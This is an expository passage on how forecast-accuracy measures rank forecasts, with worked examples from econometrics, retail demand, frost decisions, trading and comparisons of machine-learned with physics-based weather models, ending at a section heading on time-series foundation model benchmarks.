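A real forecaster has to estimate a, which matters more at longer horizons. If the estimate is off by a small amount d, the forecast aʰyₜ is off by about haʰ⁻¹d times yₜ. With T past observations, the variance of d is about (1 − a²)/T. Always predicting the long-run mean avoids this error but ignores aʰyₜ altogether. The estimated model is therefore the better choice only if

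h²a²ʰ⁻²(1 − a²) / T < a²ʰ

which simplifies to

h < a√T / √(1 − a²)

The right-hand side is approximately the estimate's t-ratio, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Hendry states the rule roughly as requiring a t-ratio greater than h. Economists usually accept a coefficient with a t-ratio of 2, but by this rule such a coefficient doesn't help from the second step on.

The rule has limited practical importance. With a = 0.5 and 100 observations, the t-ratio is about 5.8, so the constant becomes the better forecast at six steps, where the difference in MSE is about 0.002 per cent of the variance of the series. Hendry reports that the effect was also small in simulations and that the rule does not extend easily to models with several variables.

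Changes in the economy cause larger errors than imprecise estimates do, and they too can make the ranking depend on the horizon. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, describe a study of the Norwegian central bank's econometric model by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen. Simple extrapolations were more accurate than the model at horizons of up to four quarters, even though they fitted past data badly. At 12 quarters the model was more accurate. The extrapolations had smaller biases, but their errors had a greater variance, which outweighed the smaller biases at long horizons.

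Suppose a series fluctuates around a mean of 0 with independent noise of variance 1, and the mean jumps to 3. A model that still uses the old mean has an MSE of 1 + 3² = 10. Once the latest value comes from after the jump, the no-change forecast has an MSE of 2. The model's U2 rises from 0.71 before the jump to 2.24 after it. But from the second step on, both methods predict no change from one period to the next, so their errors for the changes are identical. U2 for the change is therefore 1 both before and after the jump, and looking only at changes would miss the model's failure.

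### Variables that move together

Many economic series, such as short-term and long-term interest rates, wander without returning to a fixed level but stay close to each other, and are called cointegrated. By the mid-1990s, many economists believed that a model that included this relationship would forecast much better at long horizons. Christoffersen and Diebold (1998) proved in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* that the usual measures show no such gain.

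Their example has two series:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Here x is a random walk, and y differs from it by a temporary gap v. The steps of x and the gap v each have a variance of 1. A forecaster who uses the two series jointly predicts that both will equal the current value of x, because today's gap disappears by the next period. At a horizon of h periods, the MSE is h for x and h + 1 for y.

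A forecaster who treats the series separately makes the same forecast of x. To forecast y, this forecaster has only y's past values and cannot tell how much of the latest movement is temporary. The best forecast is a weighted average of those values, with an MSE of h + 1.618. The extra 0.618 comes from misjudging today's gap and is the same at every horizon.

| Horizon | Total MSE, joint | Total MSE, separate | Ratio | Ratio by the alternative measure |
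|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.62 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.62 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 25 | 25.62 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| 50 | 101 | 101.62 | 1.01 | 1.31 |

The ratio of total MSEs approaches 1 because the unpredictable movements of x account for a growing share of both totals. Modelling the link between the series therefore helps at short horizons but makes almost no difference at long ones, the opposite of what most economists believed.

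The separate forecasts do not drift apart either. Their error in forecasting the gap between y and x has a variance of 1.618 at every horizon, compared with 1 for the joint forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold prove that this variance stays finite for cointegrated series in general, because the series stay together whether or not the forecaster models the cointegration.

For someone who trades on the gap between two interest rates, a 62 per cent higher MSE is a serious loss, but it barely changes the total MSE at 50 periods. Christoffersen and Diebold's alternative adds the MSE for the gap to the MSE for the one-period change in x. This gives 1 + 1 for the joint forecasts and 1.618 + 1 for the separate ones, so the ratio is 1.31 at every horizon.

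They present this as one possibility among many. It requires the forecaster to know which combination of the series stays stable, although economic theory often suggests one. It also gives equal weight to the gap and to the change in x, and a user who cares about only one of them should score only that. The GFESM would also show the difference, since over horizons 1 to h it is 1 for the joint forecasts and 1 + 0.618h for the separate ones.

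Christoffersen and Diebold also explain why earlier simulations seemed to support the common belief. In 1987, Engle and Yoo compared a cointegrated model with an unrestricted model of the levels, and the unrestricted model did badly at long horizons. Engle and Yoo attributed this to the missing tie between the series. But with limited data, estimates of an unrestricted model tend to imply that each series returns to a fixed mean. These series do not, and the resulting errors grow with the horizon.

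Christoffersen and Diebold ran 4,000 simulations with samples of 100 observations to separate the two explanations. They added a model of the changes, which lets each series wander but contains no tie between them. At long horizons its total MSE was as low as the cointegrated model's, so the tie could not have been the reason for Engle and Yoo's result. It was worse than the cointegrated model at every horizon by the alternative measure. Christoffersen and Diebold found the same pattern, which nobody had remarked on, in the published results of three other simulation studies, including the one Clements and Hendry had used to argue for the GFESM.

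## Three simulated forecasters: each measure rewards a different kind of forecast

Which forecaster is best can depend on the measure, even when the series, horizon and units are fixed. In a simulation by Gneiting, a forecaster who knows exactly how the data arise loses on three of four common measures to forecasters who each repeat a single number every day.

The series is a volatile daily asset value, yₜ = zₜ². Here zₜ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σₜ², and

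σₜ² = 0.20 zₜ₋₁² + 0.75 σₜ₋₁² + 0.05

A large value on one day makes a large value more likely on the next, so calm periods alternate with bursts of volatility. The mean of yₜ given the past is σₜ², which averages 1 over the long run.

The statistician knows σₜ² and forecasts it. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Their average scores over 100,000 days were:

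| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

Only squared error ranks the statistician first, and U2 gives the same order. Gneiting's equations imply a long-run U2 of 0.78 for the statistician, 0.95 for the pessimist and 1.32 for the optimist, so even the pessimist beats the no-change forecast.

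The statistician does badly on absolute error because the outcomes are skewed. The value is below σₜ² on 68 per cent of days and far above it on a few. A forecast of the mean is therefore usually too high, and absolute error gives the few very high days less weight than squared error does. Those days also make the simulated MSE unreliable. The equations imply a long-run MSE of about 11 for the statistician, but the simulation gave less than half that because even 100,000 days contained too few extreme bursts.

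### The best forecast for each measure

Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and also knows in advance which measure will be used. He forecasts σₜ² for squared error, 0.455σₜ² for absolute error, almost zero for percentage error and 2.366σₜ² when the error is divided by the forecast. His scores, in the same order, are 5.07, 0.86, 1.00 and 0.75. He matches the statistician on squared error and beats all three of the other forecasters on the remaining measures.

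A measure S is consistent for some feature of the possible outcomes, such as their mean, if forecasting that feature always gives the lowest expected score. If t is the feature, then for every other forecast f,

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(f, Y)]

Squared error is consistent for the mean. For absolute error, raising f slightly makes the error larger if the outcome is below f and smaller if it is above, so

d/df E|Y − f| = P(Y < f) − P(Y > f)

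The expected absolute error is smallest when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast f, so the best forecast is the median. A percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome y, so the best forecast becomes the median after weighting each possible outcome by an extra 1/y. Dividing by the forecast instead gives each outcome an extra weight of y, so that measure, like U1, lets a forecaster improve the score by forecasting higher values.

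Suppose that sales will be 1, 4 or 10 with equal probability. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | Error as % of outcome | Error as % of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4.00 | 55 | 400 |
| 4 (median) | 15 | 3.00 | 120 | 75 |
| 5 (mean) | 14 | 3.33 | 158 | 67 |
| 10 | 39 | 5.00 | 350 | 50 |

Each of the four forecasts scores best on one measure. Forecasting the lowest possible outcome scores best on percentage error, although sales will exceed that forecast two times in three.

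### A product that usually doesn't sell

Now let daily demand for a product be 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The median is 0 and the mean is 2.

| Forecast | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 |

A shop that chose its forecasting software by MAE would prefer a program that always predicts zero sales, even though the shop should expect to sell 200 units over 100 days. Daily forecasts of 2, the mean, add up to that total, so the mean is the right forecast for deciding how much to buy for the whole period.

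The number of units the shop should stock each morning also depends on the costs of unsold units and missed sales, so neither forecast is enough to decide it. If an unsold unit costs £1 and a missed sale costs £2, the expected daily cost is £4.00 with no stock, £3.60 with two units and £3.00 with five. The shop should stock five, although average demand is two. If a missed sale also costs £1, the expected cost equals the MAE and the shop should stock nothing.

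Granger studied such unequal costs in 1969. When each unit of underforecasting costs a and each unit of overforecasting costs b, the best forecast is the value that the outcome will fall below with probability a/(a + b). As Clements explains, Granger suggested a shortcut, which is to make the usual least-squares forecast and then add a constant chosen to minimise the cost of past errors. If the errors are normally distributed and underforecasts cost three times as much as overforecasts, the constant is about 0.67 standard deviations of the error.

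### Telling forecasters the measure

Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either disclose the measure beforehand or name the feature they want, such as the mean, and then use a measure consistent for that feature. If a competition uses measures that reward different features, it should let entrants submit a separate forecast for each.

Common practice falls short of this. In three surveys of businesses published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used percentage errors and 6 to 10 per cent used squared errors. Few forecasters judged by percentage errors can have meant to forecast a median weighted by 1/y. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, notes that some economic surveys ask what respondents "expect", which a statistician would read as the mean, while the Livingston survey of economists asks only for "your forecast".

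*Coherence and elicitability* (2013) points out that a measure unsuited to the quantity being forecast can rank skilful forecasts below an uninformed no-change forecast. For some quantities, no suitable measure exists. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to describe the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

### When two measures both reward the mean

Naming the mean still doesn't guarantee a single ranking, because squared error belongs to a large family of measures that are all consistent for it. Take any function φ whose curve bends upwards everywhere, and let

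L(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

With φ(y) = y², this is the squared error. With φ(y) = −log y, it is QLIKE, a measure for positive quantities that economists use for forecasts of volatility:

QLIKE = y/f − log(y/f) − 1

If m is the mean, the expected loss from forecasting f exceeds the expected loss from forecasting m by φ(m) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(m − f). This difference is never negative, because a curve that bends upwards lies above its tangents. The mean is therefore the best forecast under every measure in the family, but the measures can rank other forecasts differently.

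Suppose the mean is 2 in every period, forecaster A always forecasts 1, and forecaster B always forecasts 3.5. A's MSE is 1.00 above the lowest possible and B's is 2.25 above it, so A ranks first. By QLIKE, the excess is 0.31 for A and 0.13 for B, so B ranks first. The rankings differ because MSE depends on the difference between the forecast and the mean, whereas QLIKE depends on their ratio, and A is off by a factor of 2 while B is off by a factor of 1.75.

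Patton proved that every measure in the family gives the same ranking, apart from chance, if three conditions hold: one forecaster knows everything the other knows, both models are correct, and neither contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the measure.

In one of Patton's simulations, the true model predicts each value from the previous five. One forecaster knows this form but has to estimate the coefficients from 100 observations. Another always forecasts no change. The no-change forecast has the lower MSE, so the estimated model's U2 is above 1. But with φ(y) = |y|ᵏ, where k = 2 is squared error, the estimated model ranks first once k exceeds about 3.5.

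Patton also compared forecasts of US consumer price inflation for 1982–2016. By squared error, the Federal Reserve staff were the most accurate, followed by professional forecasters and then households. The professionals ranked ahead of households when k was below about 3.5 and behind them when it was higher. None of the differences was statistically significant, so these data illustrate the problem but don't show who was better. Among individual professionals, one pair switched order as k varied and another did not.

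Patton concludes from this that a survey should announce one specific measure, so that forecasters can fit their imperfect models to it. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows, however, that one forecast can beat another by every measure in the family even if both are highly imperfect. For example, if the mean is always 2, a forecast of 3 beats a forecast of 4 by every measure. With a constant mean and constant forecasts, the ranking can differ between measures only if one forecast is too high and the other too low.

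### Judging forecasts by decisions

One way to choose the one measure to announce is by the loss that results from acting on a wrong forecast. Theil had started from the welfare that a government loses in this way. Granger and Pesaran returned to this approach in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, observing that meteorologists judged forecasts by the decisions they led to but that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned the idea.

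Their basic case has two possible states and two possible actions. Clements illustrates it with a council deciding whether to grit the roads before a possible frost. If gritting costs 1 and prevents accidents that would cost D in a frost, the council should grit when the probability of frost is above 1/D.

Suppose that the true probability of frost on certain nights is 0.25. Forecaster A says 0.15 and forecaster B says 0.50. If frost counts as 1 and no frost as 0, A's expected MSE is 0.1975 and B's is 0.25. For a council with D = 5, the threshold for gritting is 0.20. If the council follows A, it doesn't grit and expects to lose 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 a night. If it follows B, it grits and pays 1, so B is the better forecaster for this council despite the higher MSE.

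A council with D = 3 has a threshold of one third. It loses 0.75 a night by following A and 1 by following B, so it should prefer A.

Granger and Pesaran also connected such costs to the Kuipers score, which meteorologists already used. It is the share of frosts that the forecaster predicted minus the share of frost-free nights with a false alarm, so always predicting frost scores zero. If the costs are constant and the council's threshold equals the overall frequency of frost, the score is proportional to the value of the forecasts. With any other threshold, the score gives missed frosts and false alarms the wrong relative weight.

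### Interest-rate forecasts and trading profits

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms buy professional forecasts when a naive model often has about the same RMSE. According to Chan (2002), they used forecasts of US Treasury bill rates one to nine months ahead, for January 1982 to December 1987. The forecasts came from a professional service, a statistical model, the forward and futures markets, and simple rules such as no change. Chan counts six methods in one place and seven in another.

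Leitch and Tanner simulated trades of one Treasury bill futures contract, whose price falls when interest rates rise. They used four rules:

- sell if the forecast is for higher rates and buy if it is for lower rates;
- do the same, but stay out of the market if the forecast is for no change;
- trade only if the forecast and the market point in opposite directions;
- sell if the forecast is above the rate implied by the futures price and buy if it is below.

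Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, found no significant correlation between RMSE and profit. The correlation often had the wrong sign, with larger errors accompanying higher profits. Getting the direction right was strongly correlated with profit.

A forecast with a larger error can be more profitable if it gets the direction right. If the rate rises by 0.2 points, someone who predicted a fall of 0.1 has an error of 0.3 and loses money, while someone who predicted a rise of 1 point has an error of 0.8 and makes a profit. In a teaching example from the Economics Network, one forecast has an MSE of 11 and another has an MSE of 44,558, but only the second predicts direction significantly better than chance.

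But the evidence against RMSE is weak. With seven methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. Chan reports that Roy Batchelor later found significant positive correlations between rankings by RMSE and by profit, except for trades made before the forecasts' release. Batchelor suggested that Leitch and Tanner had used too few forecasts and distorted the comparison by including a consensus and a no-change forecast.

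Directional accuracy is also an incomplete guide to profit. A trader who correctly predicts the direction of nine 1-point moves but gets one 20-point move wrong is right 90 per cent of the time but loses 11 points overall.

Dorfman and McIntosh tested the choice of measure more directly, with three sets of forecasts of hog prices over 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992. Each quarter, they simulated trading one contract on the forecast with the best record over the previous year. The average profit depended on how they defined the best record:

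| Forecast chosen by | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Lowest MSE | $341 |
| Highest trading profit | $669 |
| Highest profit after an allowance for risk | $669 to $911 |

The last row shows a range because it covers different degrees of risk aversion. Choosing by MSE gave the lowest average profit, but the gap between $341 and $669 could be due to chance. The profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, so each average has a standard error of about $250 or more if the quarters were independent.

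### A score for unknown users

Past profit is a noisy measure and depends on the trading rule. Dorfman and McIntosh regard that dependence as an advantage, but admit that it makes results harder to compare across studies than MSEs. A statistical agency or weather service has an additional problem, because it publishes one forecast for thousands of users whose costs it does not know. Granger, who favoured judging forecasts by decisions, acknowledged that "real-world cost functions are rarely available".

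*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends the user's own cost function if there is one, and otherwise a measure that encourages honest forecasts. Squared error encourages honest forecasts when people want the mean, and it can also be interpreted in terms of decisions.

Imagine many investors, each with a project that costs θ and will return y. They invest if the forecast f is above θ. An investor makes the wrong choice only if θ lies between f and y, and then loses the difference between y and θ. Adding up these losses for investors whose costs are evenly spread gives

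∫ |y − θ| dθ = (y − f)² / 2

where the integral runs between f and y. Ranking forecasts by MSE is therefore the same as ranking them by the total loss of all these investors.

The other measures in Patton's family correspond to investors whose costs are not evenly spread. Each cost θ has a weight of φ″(θ), which is constant for squared error and 1/θ² for QLIKE. This is why the two measures ranked forecasts of 1 and 3.5 differently when the mean was 2. Investors who use the low forecast turn down worthwhile projects that cost between 1 and 2, and those who use the high one accept bad projects that cost between 2 and 3.5. QLIKE gives the cheaper projects more weight.

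By the same argument, if the councils' thresholds are evenly spread between 0 and 1, forecaster A causes less total loss than B, in agreement with the MSE. The council with a threshold of 0.20 should still follow B, but it needs the individual forecasts and the dates of past frosts to find that out, because it cannot work out its own losses from the two MSEs.

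## Machine-learned weather forecasts: low squared error and smoothed storms

Forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, and since 2022 developers have trained neural networks on past weather to minimise that error. On average, these models now have a lower RMSE than the physics-based models that weather services have run for decades. But they tend to make storms too weak, and the physics-based models can have the lower RMSE for record-breaking weather.

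### How learned models overtook physics-based ones

A physics-based model solves equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A learned model such as GraphCast has no such equations, and its developers instead adjusted its parameters to reduce its squared error on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast predicts global weather six hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the starting point for the next six hours. Its training included chains of 12 such steps, so it was also trained to reduce squared error in forecasts up to three days ahead.

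Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Advect*, compared several learned models with HRES over 2022, including their own, PARADIS. They scored forecasts of the 500-hectopascal surface, about 5.5 km up, whose ridges and troughs steer the weather below. Converted into metres of height, the RMSEs were:

| Forecast | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIS | 4.0 | 12.2 | 27.6 | 76.9 |
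| GraphCast | 4.1 | 12.6 | 27.7 | 74.9 |
| Aurora | 4.5 | 12.5 | 27.1 | 68.6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 4.7 | 13.9 | 30.4 | 80.8 |
| HRES | 4.9 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 82.9 |
| Average for the time of year | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

GraphCast's RMSE was 16 per cent lower than HRES's at one day and 10 per cent lower at ten days. Aurora's advantage over HRES grew from 8 to 17 per cent. PARADIS also had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature and wind near the ground at every lead time.

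The comparison is somewhat unfair to HRES. Pereira and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, but HRES starts from a different estimate of the current weather. ERA5 also uses observations made several hours after a forecast's starting time. Bonavita (2023) estimates in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* that starting from ERA5 adds about six hours of forecast skill.

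ECMWF now runs a learned system alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the learned system is better for temperature near the ground at all lead times and for rainfall in the first half of the forecast. It is worse for temperature at 100 hectopascals, about 16 km up.

### The double penalty

Suppose a storm of height 10 is at the third of five grid points in a row. A forecast that puts the same storm at the fourth point is wrong by 10 at both the third and fourth points, so its MSE is 200/5 = 40. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast of no storm is wrong only at the third point and has an MSE of 20. A forecast of 5 at both the third and fourth points has an MSE of 10, the lowest of the three.

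If the storm is equally likely to be at either point, a forecast of 5 at each is the mean. As the forecast looks further ahead, the storm could be in more places. With k equally likely positions, the mean is a storm of height 10/k at each of them:

| Possible positions | Height in the mean forecast | Expected MSE, mean | Expected MSE, full storm at one position | MSE, no storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
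| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 20 |

A model trained on squared error therefore forecasts flatter storms as the lead time grows. Anyone relying on its forecasts to warn of heights above 8 would get no warning once the storm had two possible positions.

The same reasoning applies separately to weather patterns of each size. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that squared error is lowest when the ratio of a pattern's forecast strength to its real strength equals the correlation between forecast and outcome. In a forecast that minimizes squared error, patterns thousands of kilometres across keep most of their strength for days because they stay predictable, while smaller ones soon fade.

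They also saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the strength of the forecasts quickly adjusted to match their correlation with the outcomes, and the two then rose together as the model learned. When they extended the training to 72 hours, the forecasts became smoother at longer lead times. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports that training one of ECMWF's learned models over 72 hours excessively damped even patterns more than about 1,900 km long, so the researchers used a shorter period.

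### How much of the lead comes from smoothing?

The table of RMSEs gives a rough estimate of r, the correlation between forecast and outcome when both are measured as departures from the seasonal average. Let V be the variance of the weather around that average. A forecast that varies as much as the weather does has an MSE of 2(1 − r)V. At ten days, HRES has almost the same error as the seasonal average, whose MSE is V, so r is about 0.5.

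Halving every departure in the HRES forecast would reduce its MSE to (1 − r²)V, or 0.75V, and its RMSE from 82.9 to about 72 metres. That is below GraphCast's 74.9 but above Aurora's 68.6. Most of the learned models' lead at ten days could therefore come from smoothing alone. At five days, where r is about 0.93, shrinking the departures by the best factor would only reduce the RMSE from 31.6 to 31.0, well above GraphCast's 27.7.

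This calculation shrinks patterns of all sizes equally, and a correction that mainly removed small patterns would help HRES more. But Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers compared it with HRES after allowing for optimal blurring, and that smoothing did not explain all of GraphCast's lead. The learned models seem to have better information about the next few days, and smoothing adds to their advantage at longer lead times.

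Pereira and colleagues found that the models with the lowest ten-day RMSE also lost the most variability. Baguan and FuXi had the lowest RMSEs in 2020, at about 64 and 65 metres, compared with 82 for HRES. Their forecasts became much smoother after about day five. A weather service that chose between learned models by their ten-day RMSE would tend to pick the smoothest.

### Lost detail and weak storms

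Bonavita examined Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, using forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019. Its forecasts had too little energy in patterns smaller than about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only about 30 km apart. HRES kept nearly the same energy at every lead time.

The smoothing also affected the relationships between variables. Away from the tropics, wind and pressure are normally nearly in balance, and departures from that balance drive the rising air that produces rain. In Pangu-Weather, these departures shrank faster than the wind did. Rising and sinking motions over the oceans were about 40 per cent weaker than in a physics-based model of similar resolution, though that figure comes from only four days in September 2023. Storms were also affected, and a lower central pressure means a stronger storm. For Typhoon Doksuri, Pangu-Weather forecast a central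 pressure of 986 hectopascals five and a half days ahead, while ECMWF's physics-based model forecast 957. The actual pressure was 944.

Training on absolute error, as Pangu-Weather's developers did, can also cause smoothing. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, and in the five-point example the median is no storm once the storm has three or more possible positions.

Subich and colleagues tried to keep the detail by changing the training measure. In the first of the two ways of splitting the MSE in the ten-period example, the last term is 2(1 − r)sₒsₚ, where sₚ and sₒ measure how much the forecasts and outcomes vary. Shrinking sₚ reduces this term, so a model can make up for poor correlation by forecasting weaker patterns. To remove this incentive, they replaced sₒsₚ with the larger of the two squares, for patterns of each size separately:

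adjusted MSE = (sₚ − sₒ)² + 2(1 − r) × (the larger of sₒ² and sₚ²)

If sₒ is 1 and r is 0.5, halving sₚ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ordinary MSE from 1 to 0.75 but raises the adjusted MSE from 1 to 1.25.

They retrained GraphCast with this measure and tested it on data from 2022. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the energy in patterns about 1,250 km long. They describe the change as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km, but the two figures use different criteria, since 160 km is the scale below which the retrained model had too much energy rather than too little.

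The gain for tropical cyclones is easier to interpret. The original GraphCast's cyclones became weaker as the lead time grew, while those in the retrained model stayed about as strong as in ECMWF's estimates of the actual weather. The two versions had equivalent position errors. Both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it far too weak.

ECMWF's own learned model had a similar problem with Storm Éowyn in January 2025. ECMWF found that the model's two-day forecast placed the strongest winds better than the physics-based forecast did, but put their speed at 33 metres per second instead of 46.

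### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather outside the range seen in 1979–2017. They counted any value beyond the previous extreme for that grid cell and calendar month as a record. By this definition, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, many of them from the same events in neighbouring cells.

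Across all weather in 2020, the learned models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. GraphCast and FuXi also beat it for temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three learned models at almost every lead time, most clearly at short ones. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The ranking was the same in 2018.

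Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot extrapolate well beyond their training data. But smoothing could produce the same reversal in a model that had lost no information. Suppose that forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. Multiplying every forecast's departure from average by 0.8 gives these MSEs, in units of the variance of the outcomes:

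| Forecast | All outcomes | Outcomes three standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Multiplied by 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.40 |

The weaker forecast is 10 per cent better overall but almost twice as bad on the extremes. The two contain the same information, because dividing the weaker one by 0.8 gives the other. Judging forecasts on cases selected by their outcome favours bold forecasts, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

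Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further tests. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by various amounts, which largely compensates for forecasts that are not extreme enough. They then counted how many of the actual records each model predicted and how many of its predicted records occurred. HRES still did better. This is stronger evidence than the RMSE on records. One weakness is that the main comparison scored HRES against ECMWF's operational estimates and the learned models against ERA5, but HRES also did better when they scored it and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same estimates.

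### The reply from probabilistic forecasts

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that such comparisons involve two different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one of them. A muted forecast of an extreme is therefore what minimizing squared error should produce.

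ECMWF's own forecasts support the argument. ECMWF also runs its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. In Bonavita's comparison, the average of these runs had a much lower RMSE than HRES beyond about three days. But Wessel and colleagues found that HRES had a much lower RMSE than the average on record heat. This does not show that averaging damaged the physics, although HRES also had the advantage of a finer grid.

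The argument doesn't apply to every fault of the learned models. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather did not behave like the average of ECMWF's runs. It had too little fine detail in the first day, when the average still had plenty, and too much energy in larger patterns at five days. Its RMSE was also clearly higher than the average's at longer lead times, so it was not a particularly good estimate of the mean.

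Wessel and colleagues compared sets of forecasts instead of single ones. For 2022, they tested two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, against ECMWF's 50 physics-based runs. Each learned model also produces dozens of different forecasts from the same starting point. The comparison used the Brier score, which is the MSE of the forecast probabilities, calculated as in the frost example. Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24 per cent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based runs, and 21 per cent lower for GenCast. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, while 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's forecasts.

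A standard statistical correction of the physics-based runs reduced their misses to 9 to 16 per cent, which means much of that gap was easy to close. The corrected runs still had a worse Brier score than either learned model.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and three days ahead the physics-based runs had the better Brier score for records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were ahead again, by 7 to 19 per cent at around three days. Even so, about half of the heat records at those stations were hotter than every forecast from either learned model.

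Given these results, learned models can probably forecast temperatures above the highest in their training data. But the results cover only heat in a single year, so they don't address Zhang and colleagues' findings on cold and wind.

### Why probabilistic training keeps more detail

WeatherNext 2 learned from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for a set of forecasts x and an outcome y is

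CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where x′ is another forecast from the same set. The second term rewards forecasts that differ from each other. At the third grid point in the storm example, the outcome is 0 or 10 with equal probability. If every forecast is 5, the CRPS is 5. If half the forecasts are 0 and half are 10, it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so the model gains by producing full-strength storms in some forecasts and none in others.

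Each of these forecasts looks worse by RMSE. In Pereira and colleagues' comparison, a single forecast from the model behind WeatherNext 2 had an RMSE of 32.3 metres at five days and 83.2 at ten, slightly higher than HRES and well above GraphCast. A buyer who ranked single forecasts by RMSE would reject this model because its forecasts keep detail that smoother models lose, and that detail raises the RMSE.

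Training on the CRPS has a weakness too, because developers usually calculate it one location at a time. For two locations, a set in which half the forecasts have storms at both and half have none gets the same score as a set in which half have a storm only at the first and half only at the second. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports faults of this kind in Google's newest system. Individual forecasts show faint hexagonal patterns, especially in rainfall, and some temperature forecasts jump every six hours. The faults largely disappear from percentiles and probabilities.

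### The newest systems

WeatherNext 3 forecasts surface weather on a grid of about 11 km, as fine as that of the best global physics-based ensemble. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) for temperature at weather stations is up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based runs at short lead times. Over six weeks in the summer of 2026, its upper-air forecasts for the first week ahead were about 10 per cent better than those of ECMWF's learned system.

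The evidence on damaging weather is more limited. WeatherNext 3 improved only slightly on its predecessor for the tracks and strength of tropical cyclones, and its forecasts of their strength differed too little from each other. Heavy rainfall was too rare to score reliably, so Rasp and colleagues tested only up to 4 mm in six hours, which is not extreme.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four other probabilistic models, including GenCast. In all of them, small differences at the start grew into large ones, as they do in the real atmosphere, which Pangu-Weather had failed to reproduce. But the four models did not accurately represent the flow of energy between large and small patterns.

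The physics-based models have improved as well. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that an upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's scores outside the tropics by several per cent. Comparisons for 2020 and 2022 therefore use an older version of the model. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that statistical correction removed much of the difference between ECMWF's physics-based and learned ensembles. Most of the significant differences that remained were at short lead times, where the physics-based forecasts were better.

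## Benchmarks for general-purpose time-series models: how one score is built from many tasks

Time-series foundation models, including Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai, are neural networks trained on large mixed collections of series, such as electricity use, retail sales and web traffic. A user can supply the past values of a series that was not in the training data and get a forecast without refitting the model. Because these models are meant to forecast almost any series, researchers rank them by combining errors from many unrelated tasks into one score, and the ranking depends on how they combine the errors.

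### Standardised MSE

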